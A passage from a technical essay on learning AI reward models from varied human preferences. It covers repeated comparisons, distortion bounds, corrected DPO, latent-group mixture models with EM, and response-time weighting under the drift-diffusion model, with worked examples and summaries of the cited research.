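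The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their underlying direction is taken into account, but people may remember their first answer. Someone who chose at random the first time may repeat that answer to be consistent. If everybody did this, an indifferent population would give matching answers 100% of the time and look like two opposed groups. To reduce this effect, a developer can leave a few weeks between the questions or change the order of the responses, though an interval also gives people time to change their minds. Saravanan and colleagues had no human data, so they couldn't show how large this problem is.

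Like other measures of spread, τ may be high because annotators differ in taste or in how they read their instructions, rather than in their values.

### When two answers are too few

Two answers are enough to detect the disagreement in the divided population, but not to determine which response it prefers on average. The reversed population, in which A should come first, also gives a 50% vote share and matching answers 63.5% of the time. The formula for τ gives the same value for both populations because they have the same variance.

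Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many answers per person are enough. Their methods rest on a way of writing the Bradley-Terry utility gap as an infinite sum. Averaged over the population, it becomes

average gap = sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of (share who answer A k times in a row − share who answer B k times in a row) / k

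The first term requires one answer per person, the second requires two, and so on. In the divided population, the first two terms are zero. The third isn't, because 20.6% of people would answer A three times in a row and 24.7% would answer B three times in a row. All the later terms also favour B, and the total is −0.27. In the reversed population, the two percentages are swapped. Three answers per person would therefore be enough to tell these two populations apart, but one can construct other pairs that match on three answers, or on any fixed number, and still have opposite averages.

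The later terms shrink quickly when utilities have a known limit. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers needed per person grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. Halving Δ therefore adds a roughly constant number of answers. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The obvious approach of estimating each person's utility gap separately and averaging the estimates can need a number of answers per person proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples the number. This is because capping the estimates creates a bias. If someone's true gap is at the maximum, the estimate can be too low but never too high, and asking more people doesn't cancel out this bias.

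Most people don't need to answer many times. In one of the methods, the developer draws a random number for each person, asks them the question that many times, and gives extra weight to the rare long series of answers. In simulations, people gave between 1 and 2.24 answers on average, though a few had to give many more.

Even this would be hard for a chat service to provide. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, released a dataset in January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user, even counting votes on different prompts. Repeated answers to one question will mostly have to come from paid annotators, who may differ from ordinary users.

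### How much average utility unlinked votes can cost

Missing the best response matters little if the chosen one is nearly as good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population on which the method does worst. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

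Their model gives everyone utilities between 0 and 1 and includes a number β for how decisively people choose. Someone with the largest possible gap, 1, picks their favourite with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses, however many people take part. For β = 1 this is only 1.08. For β = 5, where a person with the largest gap picks their favourite 99% of the time, it is about 2.5, and for β = 10 it is 5.

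The proof uses a population with a small, intense minority. For β = 5, suppose that 20% of people have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for the others. The other 80% have utility 0 for the special response and 0.1 for every ordinary one. When the special response is compared with an ordinary one, the minority almost always choose it and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so its vote share is almost exactly 50%. The ordinary responses also tie with one another, so a method can do no better than pick a response at random. With hundreds of responses, it will nearly always pick an ordinary one, which gives an average utility of 0.08, while the special response would give 0.20.

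The loss arises because choice probabilities change less as preferences get stronger, so strong feelings barely show up in a single vote. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, increasing the utility gap from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a choice by 23 percentage points, but increasing it from 3 to 4 raises the chance by only 3. Aouad and colleagues describe how, under some simplifying conditions, standard reward learning recovers a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is their chance of choosing the first response. On the care-home pair alone, a lukewarm supporter of A with p = 0.65 would have a weight of 0.23, while a firm opponent with p = 0.05 would have a weight of 0.05 and so count for about a fifth as much.

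Some of the distortion comes from the training method rather than from the missing links. Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about β when β is large, roughly twice the unavoidable amount. If the trained model must also stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare it has no upper limit. Nash learning from human feedback does better with the same unlinked votes. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of responses, that no other permitted policy would beat in the pooled votes. Its distortion exactly matches the formula above, so it is worth considering if a developer can't link any answers.

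Linking also does not remove the loss automatically. Even with two or more comparisons per person, the lower bound applies to every method that gives a response which loses to all its rivals a probability of at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. Most respectable voting rules have this property. In the example, a slight change in the numbers would make the special response lose every head-to-head vote while keeping by far the highest average utility. A developer with linked answers might discover this, but avoiding the loss would then mean giving everybody a response that loses a majority vote against every alternative. People who want majority support for an assistant's behaviour may reasonably refuse, and they would not count the distortion as a loss.

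These are also worst cases, in populations designed to be as difficult as possible. They show that standard training does not always guarantee high average utility, but give little indication of how much utility it loses on ordinary chat feedback.

### Correcting DPO with paired answers

Shirali and colleagues propose a modest remedy that needs two linked answers per person. Ordinary DPO treats the vote share as though one average person had cast all the votes. Their corrected version adds a term for disagreement:

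vote share for A ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V

Here m is the average utility gap between A and B, V is its variance across people, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and σ″ is its second derivative. DPO keeps only the first term. When A is ahead on average, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the vote share towards 50%. So a given majority implies a larger average gap if people disagree than if they all feel the same.

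Suppose half the population chooses A with probability 0.87 and the other half with probability 0.47, so A gets 67% of the vote. Fitting a single gap to that share gives 0.71, but the true average gap is 0.89. With the variance estimated from repeated answers, the corrected formula has a solution at 0.90.

To estimate V, the developer trains a second model on the linked pairs. It predicts the probability that one person would make two particular choices, and the two questions in a training pair can be different. The developer then applies this model to the same question twice. Let J₁ be the predicted chance that a person chooses A both times, and J₂ the chance that they choose A and then B. The sum J₁ + J₂ is the vote share, and

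V = ( J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² ) / σ′(m)²

The numerator is the variance of people's choice probabilities. In the divided population from the start of this section, it is 0.3175 − 0.25, or 0.0675. Dividing by the denominator, the squared slope of the logistic function, approximately converts this into a variance of utilities.

This is more practical than asking the same question twice, because annotators already answer many different questions and the developer only needs to keep their answers in pairs. But it reveals more about each person than a repeated answer would. It also relies on the second model to extrapolate, since the training data may contain few or no cases of anyone answering the same question twice.

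The correction works only when disagreement is moderate. If the two halves of the population choose A with probabilities 0.97 and 0.37, the vote share is still 67% and the true average gap is 1.47, but the corrected formula's only solution for m is about −2.6, which would wrongly put B far ahead. The correction also can't resolve the 75/25 example. The reversed population has the same vote share and variance, so the correction gives B no advantage over A in either case.

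Shirali and colleagues tested the corrected version of DPO in a small artificial world with 40 possible prompts and 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. Three equally common types of user preferred responses at different positions. Responses near the favourites of the two outer types had the highest average utility, but ordinary DPO favoured the compromise between them. The corrected version moved to the better positions, and moved further when the correction was stronger than the theory recommends. They didn't test it on a language model.

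### Asking every type of user

More information about annotators makes it possible to learn the best policy exactly. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one member of every user type judges each pair of responses. They assume that the types are equally common and that each follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Their method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree.

Throwing away disagreements sounds like a strange way to take account of them, but it works because firm preferences influence which way a unanimous panel goes. The chance that everybody chooses A is the product of the individual chances, and the same is true of B. Among the unanimous cases, the share that favour A is therefore

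σ(number of types × average utility gap)

which depends on the average gap and nothing else about the population. The divided population consists in effect of four equal types, three that choose A with probability 0.65 and one that chooses it with probability 0.05. All four choose A in 1.4% of cases and all four choose B in 4.1%. Single votes are tied, but unanimous panels favour B by three to one, as they should.

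The developer in the example also discards most of the data, because the panel disagrees in about 95% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable with more than three types: any training loss that works directly on the assistant, as DPO's does, can reliably find the best policy only if it ignores every case of disagreement.

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, using about 161,000 prompts with pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. They replaced the original human choices with those of three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. In the ordinary condition, one randomly chosen type labelled each pair. In the improved condition, all three types did. Shirali and colleagues then measured how often the trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the true average utility:

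| | One random type per pair | All three types, unanimous label |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. The improved condition did better in every run, although for DPO the gain varied from 1 to nearly 9 percentage points.

This is weaker support for linking answers than it may appear. The improved condition had labels from every type of user, which is far more information than two answers from one unnamed person. When the simulated users disagreed, the experimenters drew new choices from all three until the users agreed, so the experimenters never had to discard a pair. Real annotators would find this tedious, and a panel whose members firmly disagree might need thousands of rounds to reach consensus. Length is also an unusually simple thing to disagree about. The ordinary reward model, trained on unlinked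 votes, already ranked nine in ten pairs correctly, so ignoring the differences between users did limited harm, at least in this population.

The panel also requires a different kind of personal information. The developer would have to know every annotator's type, but wouldn't need to link answers over time, because each annotator could answer just one question. Shirali and colleagues suggest an alternative that avoids the waste and needs the same information. It trains a separate reward model for each type, averages their outputs, and uses the average to relabel the data before running DPO. This uses every vote, including the disagreements, but requires training and storing several models.

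## The case for modelling hidden groups

Training a separate reward model for each type of user works only if the developer knows each user's type, and usually nobody does. A mixture model, which survey researchers call a latent-class model, tries to infer the types from users' answers. It estimates how large each hidden group is and what its members prefer.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld developed latent-class analysis around 1950 to interpret attitude surveys. He assumed that answers to different questions are independent within a class, so any correlation between them comes from differences between classes. Survey researchers could look for these correlations because they had each respondent's full questionnaire. Unlinked feedback doesn't show which answers came from the same person, so a mixture model has to find the groups another way.

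In preference learning, each group has its own Bradley-Terry utilities. With two groups, the general formula that Fang and colleagues give for such mixtures becomes

P(A chosen over B) = w₁ · σ(gap in group 1) + w₂ · σ(gap in group 2)

where w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of the population, σ is the logistic function and each gap is the group's utility for A minus its utility for B. If one person has given several answers, the probability of all of them together is

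w₁ × (product of group 1's probabilities for those answers) + w₂ × (product of group 2's)

Multiplying this probability over everybody gives the likelihood, and the developer looks for the group sizes and utilities that maximize it. If the answers are unlinked, the model treats each one as coming from a different person.

### One round of expectation-maximisation

A developer could easily estimate each group's preferences if they knew who belonged to it, and could guess who belonged to it if they knew its preferences, but they start out knowing neither. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in general form in 1977, starts from a guess and alternates between the two tasks. Researchers had applied it to Bradley-Terry mixtures by 1999, according to *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025).

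Suppose four people each answer ten questions about caring for elderly relatives. Each question asks them to choose between a response that puts safety first and one that puts independence first. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a group's chance of choosing safety is the same for all ten questions. The developer starts by guessing that there are two groups of equal size, with a 60% chance of choosing safety in group 1 and a 40% chance in group 2.

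In the assignment step, the developer calculates how probable each person's answers are under each group. For someone who chose safety seven times, the odds in favour of group 1 are (0.6/0.4)⁷ × (0.4/0.6)³, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%.

| Person | Chose safety | Probability of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 of 10 | 96% |
| Second | 8 of 10 | 92% |
| Third | 7 of 10 | 84% |
| Fourth | 2 of 10 | 8% |

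In the updating step, the developer re-estimates the groups, weighting each person by these probabilities. Group 1's size becomes the average of the last column, 70%. Its chance of choosing safety becomes the average of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, weighted by the last column, which is 79%. The same calculation for group 2 gives 33%. The utility gap in favour of safety moves from 0.41 to 1.31 in group 1, and from −0.41 to −0.70 in group 2.

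In the next round's assignment step, the third person's probability of belonging to group 1 rises from 84% to 97%. Over further rounds, the estimates settle near one group with three quarters of the people, who choose safety 80% of the time, and another with the remaining quarter, who choose it 20% of the time.

Suppose instead that the same 40 answers come from 40 people who gave one each, so that 26 people chose safety and 14 chose independence. Starting from the same guess of 60% and 40%, the first round produces one group with 53% of the people, who choose safety 74% of the time, and another with 47%, who choose it 55% of the time. The procedure then stops because this mixture reproduces the 65% vote share. If the developer starts from 90% and 10%, it stops at one group with 62% of the people, who choose safety 94% of the time, and another with 38%, who choose it 17% of the time. Both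 mixtures fit the answers equally well, so the result depends entirely on the opening guess.

Even a developer who knows the groups' preferences learns little about a person from one answer. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one chooses safety 80% of the time and the other 20%. Guessing a person's group is then right 80% of the time from one answer and 98% of the time from ten. If the groups choose safety 60% and 40% of the time, the figures are 60% and 73%. Ten answers linked by a code can therefore come close to revealing a person's group, which on some topics the person may not want a company to know.

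### Mixtures that votes can and cannot separate

The 40 single answers contain only one fact, the 65% vote share, because the example treats all ten questions alike. Votes on several different pairs contain more facts, but some mixtures remain inseparable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, give a family of examples that fits the care-home question well. Response A recommends a care home, B recommends staying at home and C recommends moving in with the family. Give B a utility of zero for everyone, and compare two populations:

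| Population | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Divided over whether to move | A +2, C +2 | A −2, C −2 |
| Divided over where to move | A +2, C −2 | A −2, C +2 |

In both populations, every pair of responses ties at 50%, so no number of unlinked votes can distinguish them. The developer could tell them apart by linking two answers from each person. If each person compares A with B and C with B, people favour moving in both answers or in neither 79% of the time in the first population and 21% of the time in the second.

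Zhang and colleagues proved that if a population consists of two Bradley-Terry groups, and the developer knows the exact vote share for every pair among at least five responses, then the developer can almost always recover the group sizes and both sets of utilities. The exceptions have measure zero, so group sizes and utilities drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being one.

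Five responses are needed for the vote shares to outnumber the unknowns. With n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 vote shares and 2(n − 1) unknown utilities, since each group's utilities have an arbitrary zero point, plus one unknown group size.

| Responses | Vote shares | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution. To prove there is only one, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the equations as polynomials and used algebraic geometry to show that if one suitably chosen mixture is the only solution to its equations, the same is true of almost every mixture. They then found such a mixture and checked it with computer algebra. Each response beyond the fifth adds only two unknowns, which can be found by solving linear equations.

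The theorem doesn't contradict the general impossibility results for unlinked votes, because those results also cover fewer responses and more varied populations. It assumes perfect data and doesn't establish how many votes would be enough. A mixture close to one of the exceptions may need an enormous number. The proof covers only two groups. Fang and colleagues call mixtures of this kind "notoriously difficult to analyze".

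### Why chat data need shared features

The theorem requires many votes on each of ten pairs of responses to the same prompt. A chat service collects only one vote per pair, so it can't meet these conditions.

Even with enough votes, a developer who fitted each prompt separately wouldn't know which groups matched across prompts. The theorem lets the developer recover the two groups but not their labels, because swapping the labels leaves every vote share unchanged. This is harmless for a single prompt, but with ten prompts there are 512 ways to match up the groups. The sizes may suggest a match, for example if every prompt divides people 70/30, but the 30% who object to care homes may not be the 30% who object to strict schools, and unlinked votes on separate prompts can't show whether they are.

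Developers therefore describe responses by shared features and give each group one reward function that covers all prompts. If group 1 likes caution in medical answers, the model can predict that the group will also like caution in financial ones. Like any reward model, the function can score responses that nobody has judged. It also links each group's preferences across prompts, but only by assuming that the same features matter to the same people on every prompt.

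In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) showed how well modelling hidden groups can work with a single feature. They simulated two annotators who judged pairs of coffees served at random temperatures. One liked iced coffee, the other liked hot coffee, and the data didn't record who had judged which pair. A model that assumed one annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither liked. A model that assumed two annotators recovered both sets of preferences without being told who had made each judgement. It began as two copies of the same starting model, with a little random noise added so that they could diverge.

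Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the test on text, with one simulated annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones. The single-annotator model again compromised, producing many sentences of medium length, but this time the two-annotator method failed to separate the preferences. Some 33,000 comparisons cover coffee's single temperature scale densely, but the same number is very sparse when spread over all possible sentences.

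In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) fitted mixtures of reward models to real feedback on language models without annotator codes. A neural network estimates the group sizes from each prompt's text, so they can differ from prompt to prompt. They report that the resulting reward models captured varied preferences better than existing methods did. In two of their three training sets, however, the hidden groups were criteria of judgement rather than groups of people. The original annotators had rated responses on several qualities, and the researchers turned each quality into separate comparisons, removed the labels and mixed the comparisons together. The test therefore shows that a mixture can separate such criteria. Letting group sizes depend on the prompt also makes it harder to interpret the groups as groups of people, since the same person may count as group 1 for cooking and group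 2 for politics.

### Why three responses reveal more than two

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose changing the question instead of linking the answers. They assume that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance or style, and that people differ in their weights. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite. If the first half has a utility gap of z between two responses, the second half has a gap of −z, and the vote share is

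½ σ(z) + ½ σ(−z) = ½

for every pair, exactly as if everybody were indifferent.

Groups with opposite weights also cancel when their sizes are unequal. If 40% of people hold some set of weights, 20% hold the opposite and 40% are indifferent, the vote shares are the same as if 20% held the first set and everyone else were indifferent. This is compatible with the 2022 theorem, whose exceptions include mixtures of exact opposites. Exact opposites may be rare, but some cancellation is unavoidable if tastes vary smoothly in every direction.

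Asking people to choose the best of three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. In the care-home example, a third response could recommend a trial stay as a compromise. If the only relevant feature is how strongly a response favours moving, half the people might have utilities of +2, 0 and −2 for the care home, the trial stay and staying at home, and the other half the reverse. Every pair would still tie at 50%. In a three-way choice, though, most people in each half would pick their favourite, and only 12% of people overall would choose the trial stay, compared with 33% if everybody were indifferent.

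A three-way choice works partly because a single record shows that the same person preferred the chosen response to both of the others. The developer doesn't need a code to link the two comparisons.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem from econometrics to show that the whole distribution of weights can be recovered from one such choice per person, given unlimited people. The main conditions are that utilities are linear, that the responses vary enough in every feature, and that the options people see don't depend on their preferences. The last condition can hold for paid annotators if the developer assigns prompts at random, but it fails for users of a chat service because they write their own prompts.

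### EM-DPO and its need for codes

Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with DPO to train one language model per group. The steps differ in what they require:

| Step | What the developer does | Needs annotator codes? |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | Clusters annotators by the texts they preferred | Yes, if annotators gave several answers |
| Assignment | For each annotator and group, multiplies the group size by the probabilities that the group's model gives to all of that annotator's answers | Yes, if annotators gave several answers |
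| Group sizes | Averages the resulting group probabilities over annotators | No, once each annotator has a set of probabilities |
| Training | Trains each group's model with DPO, with every answer weighted by its annotator's probability of belonging to the group | Only to attach the weights to the answers |

The developer repeats the last three steps (five times in the experiments). After the final assignment, the developer could delete the codes and keep only the group probabilities attached to each answer. Rounding the probabilities first would be wise, because a probability stored to ten decimal places is likely to be unique to one annotator and would itself work as a code.

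If each annotator gives only one answer, no step needs codes. But the product in the assignment step then has only one factor, so the assignments are as weak as in the example of the 40 people. Three-way choices make it possible in principle to recover the distribution, but each person's group is still not obvious.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested both kinds of data on simulated annotators, with Mistral 7B as the language model. For the linked test, they used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to create 1,500 users, who answered 32 questions each. The method had to find the countries without being told them. For the unlinked test, they invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated user made one choice between phrases that might describe them. The table gives the percentage of test choices that the best-suited model for each group predicted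 correctly:

| Method | Four countries (average) | Opposite personalities | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 73.0 | 53 and 51 | 67 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 73.5 | 52 and 55 | 65 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | not tested | 58 and 58 | 63 |
| Separate models, true groups known | 74.0 | 76 and 77 | 71 |

The unlinked test supports the theory about three-way choices. These choices raised accuracy for the two opposite personalities, for whom a single model did hardly better than chance, and lowered it slightly for the third. But 58% accuracy is much closer to guessing than to the 76% or 77% that was possible with known groups. A distribution that could be recovered from unlimited data can still be hard to recover from the data available.

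The linked test is less encouraging than it may seem, because EM-DPO was only half a percentage point more accurate than ordinary DPO on average and did worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Its models did separate preferred from rejected answers by wider margins, even wider than those of models trained on the true countries. The comparison also favours methods with several models, since the researchers used each country's test data to pick the model that suited it best. Even when the true countries were known, separate models were only one point more accurate than a single model, so these polls left little room for any method to improve.

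### Fairness between inferred groups

A developer who can't tell which group a user belongs to has to offer everyone the same model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) infer groups with a version of EM, then train the model to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group. They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled data can be especially far from a group's preferences if the group is small and distinctive. In a demonstration with film reviews, a majority wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. Ordinary RLHF made the model's text more positive but not shorter.

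Maximising the lowest reward requires comparing levels of utility between groups, which choices never reveal. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by using regret:

regret of group k = (its average reward from its own best model) − (its average reward from the shared model)

Adding a constant to a group's utilities doesn't change its regret. To keep the largest regret as small as possible, the shared model is first trained with equal weight on all groups. Each group's regret is then measured, groups with high regret are given more weight, and the process repeats. Regret still depends on the scale of each group's utilities, so a group that chooses more consistently can count for more. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) deals with scale by comparing each reward with past rewards from the user's own group, but this requires knowing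 which group the user belongs to.

On the opinion polls, the fairness step reduced the largest regret to 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for choosing one of the group models at random. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26, in the same order. The researchers measured regret against the models that EM-DPO had inferred, so the results show that the shared model serves the inferred groups more evenly. This helps real people only to the extent that the inferred groups match real ones.

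### Whether the groups are real

Small groups are easy to miss. Suppose 5% of people choose independence 80% of the time and the other 95% choose it 20% of the time. Someone who chooses independence once has only a 17% chance of belonging to the minority, even if the developer has estimated both groups perfectly. Some methods, including Chakraborty and colleagues', assign each person entirely to the likeliest group. With one answer per person, they would put everybody in the majority and leave the minority's model with no data. Linking each person's answers largely solves this problem, because someone who chooses independence eight times out of ten has a more than 99% chance of belonging to the minority.

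A small group that survives may have too little data for a reliable model. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes how such a group's reward model fits its few answers too closely and then disrupts the next round of group assignments. It proposes letting every person count slightly towards every group, which makes the small group's model more stable but also pulls it towards the majority. Shen and colleagues' method penalises unequal group sizes to stop one group from dominating, so it may make a minority look larger than it is.

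The number of groups is also uncertain. Dumoulin and colleagues had to know it in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues chose it by testing different numbers on detailed answers from a few varied users, a method that again requires linked data. They settled on four groups for both datasets, although they had built the personality data from three.

A mixture model can also find groups in the answers of a single language model, where there is no population. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*) asked individual language models to compare every pair among 50 items many times. They estimated an effective number of groups, on a scale where three equal groups count as 3 and a 90/10 split counts as about 1.4. The estimate was 2.6 for human judgements about whom a runaway car should hit, and 4.5 for Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which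 of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a question with a correct answer. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four groups well and five less well, so the highest estimates are the least certain.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that a single model may draw on several consistent orderings. People may do the same, judging answers by accuracy at work and by friendliness at home. If feedback isn't linked to individuals, this looks the same as two groups of people with different standards. A setting that users choose once would suit people who always apply the same standard, but not those who switch between standards.

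Linked answers can separate lasting differences from moods, but a few answers per person won't show whether people fall into distinct groups. Suppose people's chances of choosing A are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If each person answered the same question twice, the results would look the same as those from a population of two equal groups, one choosing A 79% of the time and the other 21%. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that real preferences probably form a spectrum, and defend discrete groups as a standard approximation in psychometrics and economics. The approximation may be good enough for training two or three models that between them suit most people. It is riskier when a fairness step protects the worst-off group regardless of its size, because a group that exists only in the model can then change the answers everyone receives.

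## The case for recording side signals

Mixture models use only the votes, but a developer can also record other information with each vote. For example, a chat interface can time how long someone takes to choose between two responses without asking them for anything more. People tend to choose faster when they feel strongly. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah, Huang and Jordan prove that choices and response times together are enough to recover average utility, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. Their proof relies on a model of decision-making from psychology.

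### How the drift-diffusion model works

The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, treats a decision between two options, A and B, as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. Its movement combines a steady drift with random noise. The person chooses A when the tally reaches +b and B when it reaches −b. The response time is the time the tally takes to reach either threshold.

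The drift, v, is the person's utility for A minus their utility for B. The threshold, b, represents caution. Someone with a high threshold waits for more evidence, so they take longer and choose more consistently. Two formulas follow from the model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

average response time = b × (P(A chosen) − P(B chosen)) / v

The first is the Bradley-Terry formula with a utility gap of 2bv, so a developer who ignores the times still has ordinary Bradley-Terry data. The second is slightly rearranged from *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025). It gives shorter times for stronger preferences in either direction, and approaches b² as the drift approaches zero.

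These formulas help with the population in which 75% of people lean slightly towards A and 25% firmly prefer B. The vote is tied, although B has the higher average utility. If everyone's threshold is 1, the model predicts the following:

| Person | Chance of choosing A | Drift | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 65% | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Firm minority | 5% | −1.47 | 0.61 |
| Indifferent, for comparison | 50% | 0 | 1 |

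If an indifferent person takes ten seconds on average, the mild majority take 9.7 seconds and the firm minority 6.1.

The developer can't see who belongs to which group, but nearly everyone who chose A comes from the mild majority, while almost half of those who chose B come from the firm minority. The average response time is therefore 0.96 for A votes and 0.80 for B votes. In an indifferent population both would be 1, and in the reversed population, where A has the higher average utility, A votes would be faster. The developer can use these differences to tell all three populations apart without linking any answers.

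### Weighting each choice by its time

To turn this into an estimate, Echenique and colleagues score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, multiply each score by a weight that depends on its response time t, and take the average. The weight is a ratio of two infinite sums, in which c takes the values b, 3b, 5b and so on:

w(t) = sum of (c²/t − 1) · e^(−c²/2t) / alternating sum of c · e^(−c²/2t)

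In the alternating sum, the developer adds the first term, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. For a threshold of 1, the weights fall steeply:

| Response time | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

Echenique and colleagues chose this function because the weighted choices of a person with drift v average to exactly v, whatever v is. They also prove that no other smooth function has this property. Since the property holds for each person separately, it holds for any mixture of people, so the developer doesn't need to assume anything about how preferences are distributed.

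In the example, the average weight is 1.03 in the mild majority and 1.64 in the firm minority. The majority favour A by 30 percentage points (65% against 35%) and the minority favour B by 90 points. Without weights, the two groups cancel:

0.75 × 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.90 = 0

With weights, they don't:

0.75 × 0.30 × 1.03 − 0.25 × 0.90 × 1.64 = −0.14

Doubling this converts it to the Bradley-Terry scale and gives −0.27, the true average utility gap.

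Recording response times helps only with a suitable formula. Sawarni and colleagues assume that everybody shares the same utilities. With a threshold of 1, the drift then equals the average score divided by the average response time. This is zero for a tied vote whatever the times are, so the formula would miss the firm minority. Their method is useful for measuring strong shared preferences. When people choose A 99% of the time, a developer needs a great many votes to tell whether the true figure is 99% or 99.9%. The average response time is 0.43 in the first case and 0.29 in the second, a difference that is much easier to detect. They prove that as utilities get larger, the error grows exponentially for estimates based only on choices, but only polynomially for theirs.

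### Estimating the threshold

The weights depend on b, which the developer doesn't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers. Over a very short time, noise moves the tally much further than drift does, so the frequency of very fast answers depends mainly on the distance to the threshold and hardly at all on what people prefer.

They calculate L(λ), the average of e^(−λt) over all answers. When λ is large, slow answers contribute almost nothing to this average. The threshold estimate is

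( log L(λ) − log L(4λ) ) / √(2λ)

A simpler version uses only one value of λ, but its error shrinks more slowly as λ grows. In the 75/25 population, the true value is 1. With λ at 28, the value the paper's rule sets for 10,000 answers, the simpler version would give 0.87 and the two-part version 0.996 without sampling error. But sampling error matters because the estimate may depend on a handful of very fast answers.

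Chat feedback rarely includes many votes on one pair, so Echenique and colleagues also treat a person's utility as a weighted sum of a response's features. Each time-weighted vote is then a rough estimate of one person's utility gap, and ordinary linear regression on the feature differences gives the population's average preference for each feature. A developer could then choose the response with the highest average utility, so the loss that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable with single votes disappears as the number of answers grows. Like Chidambaram and colleagues' method for three-way choices, the regression fails when users write their own prompts.

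### Tests on simulated people and on choices about money

Echenique and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data that followed the drift-diffusion model. They generated between 1,000 and a million answers to a single question, with an average drift of 0.25. As the number of answers grew, the error of the choice-only estimate leveled off, while the error of the time-based estimate kept falling. This happened even though the choice-only method had the advantage of using the true threshold, which the time-based method had to estimate. The pattern was the same in tests with four features and up to ten million answers.

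The remaining choice-only error can be small. In one simulated population, drifts were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75. With unlimited votes, the choice-only estimate would settle at about 0.22, which has the right sign and is only 11% below the true value of 0.25.

The test on real people used 13,793 choices that Amasino and colleagues had collected from 98 participants. Each participant chose repeatedly between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of a day to a year. Echenique and colleagues estimated each participant's preferences from that person's own choices and averaged the results. They then tried to recover this average from random samples of the pooled choices, without using information about who made each choice. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of preferences weigh money and delay in the same proportion. With 5,000 choices, the time-based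 method reached about 0.998, and the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994.

This gap is very small. Expressed as angles, the estimates were about 4 and 6.5 degrees from the target. Choice-only training was already close to the right answer, so few practical decisions would have changed. The target was itself an estimate, and the comparison covered only the balance between money and delay, not the size of anyone's utilities. Most importantly, the participants compared two sums and two dates and had no long answers to read, so the test doesn't show whether the method works for chat responses.

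### An average, but no distribution

Even when the model is correct, the method produces only an average. In the care-home table, it would return zero for the indifferent population, the two camps and the two small minorities.

The response times contain more information than the method uses. With a threshold of 1, the average time would be 1 in the indifferent population, 0.76 in the one with two camps and 0.87 in the one with two small minorities. If everyone has the same threshold and the recorded time includes only the decision, the choices and times for one pair would in principle determine the whole value distribution, because each strength of preference produces its own pattern of times. But these patterns overlap heavily, so a small error in the times could cause a large error in the estimated distribution. Echenique and colleagues don't try to estimate the whole distribution this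 way.

### Do chat users fit the model?

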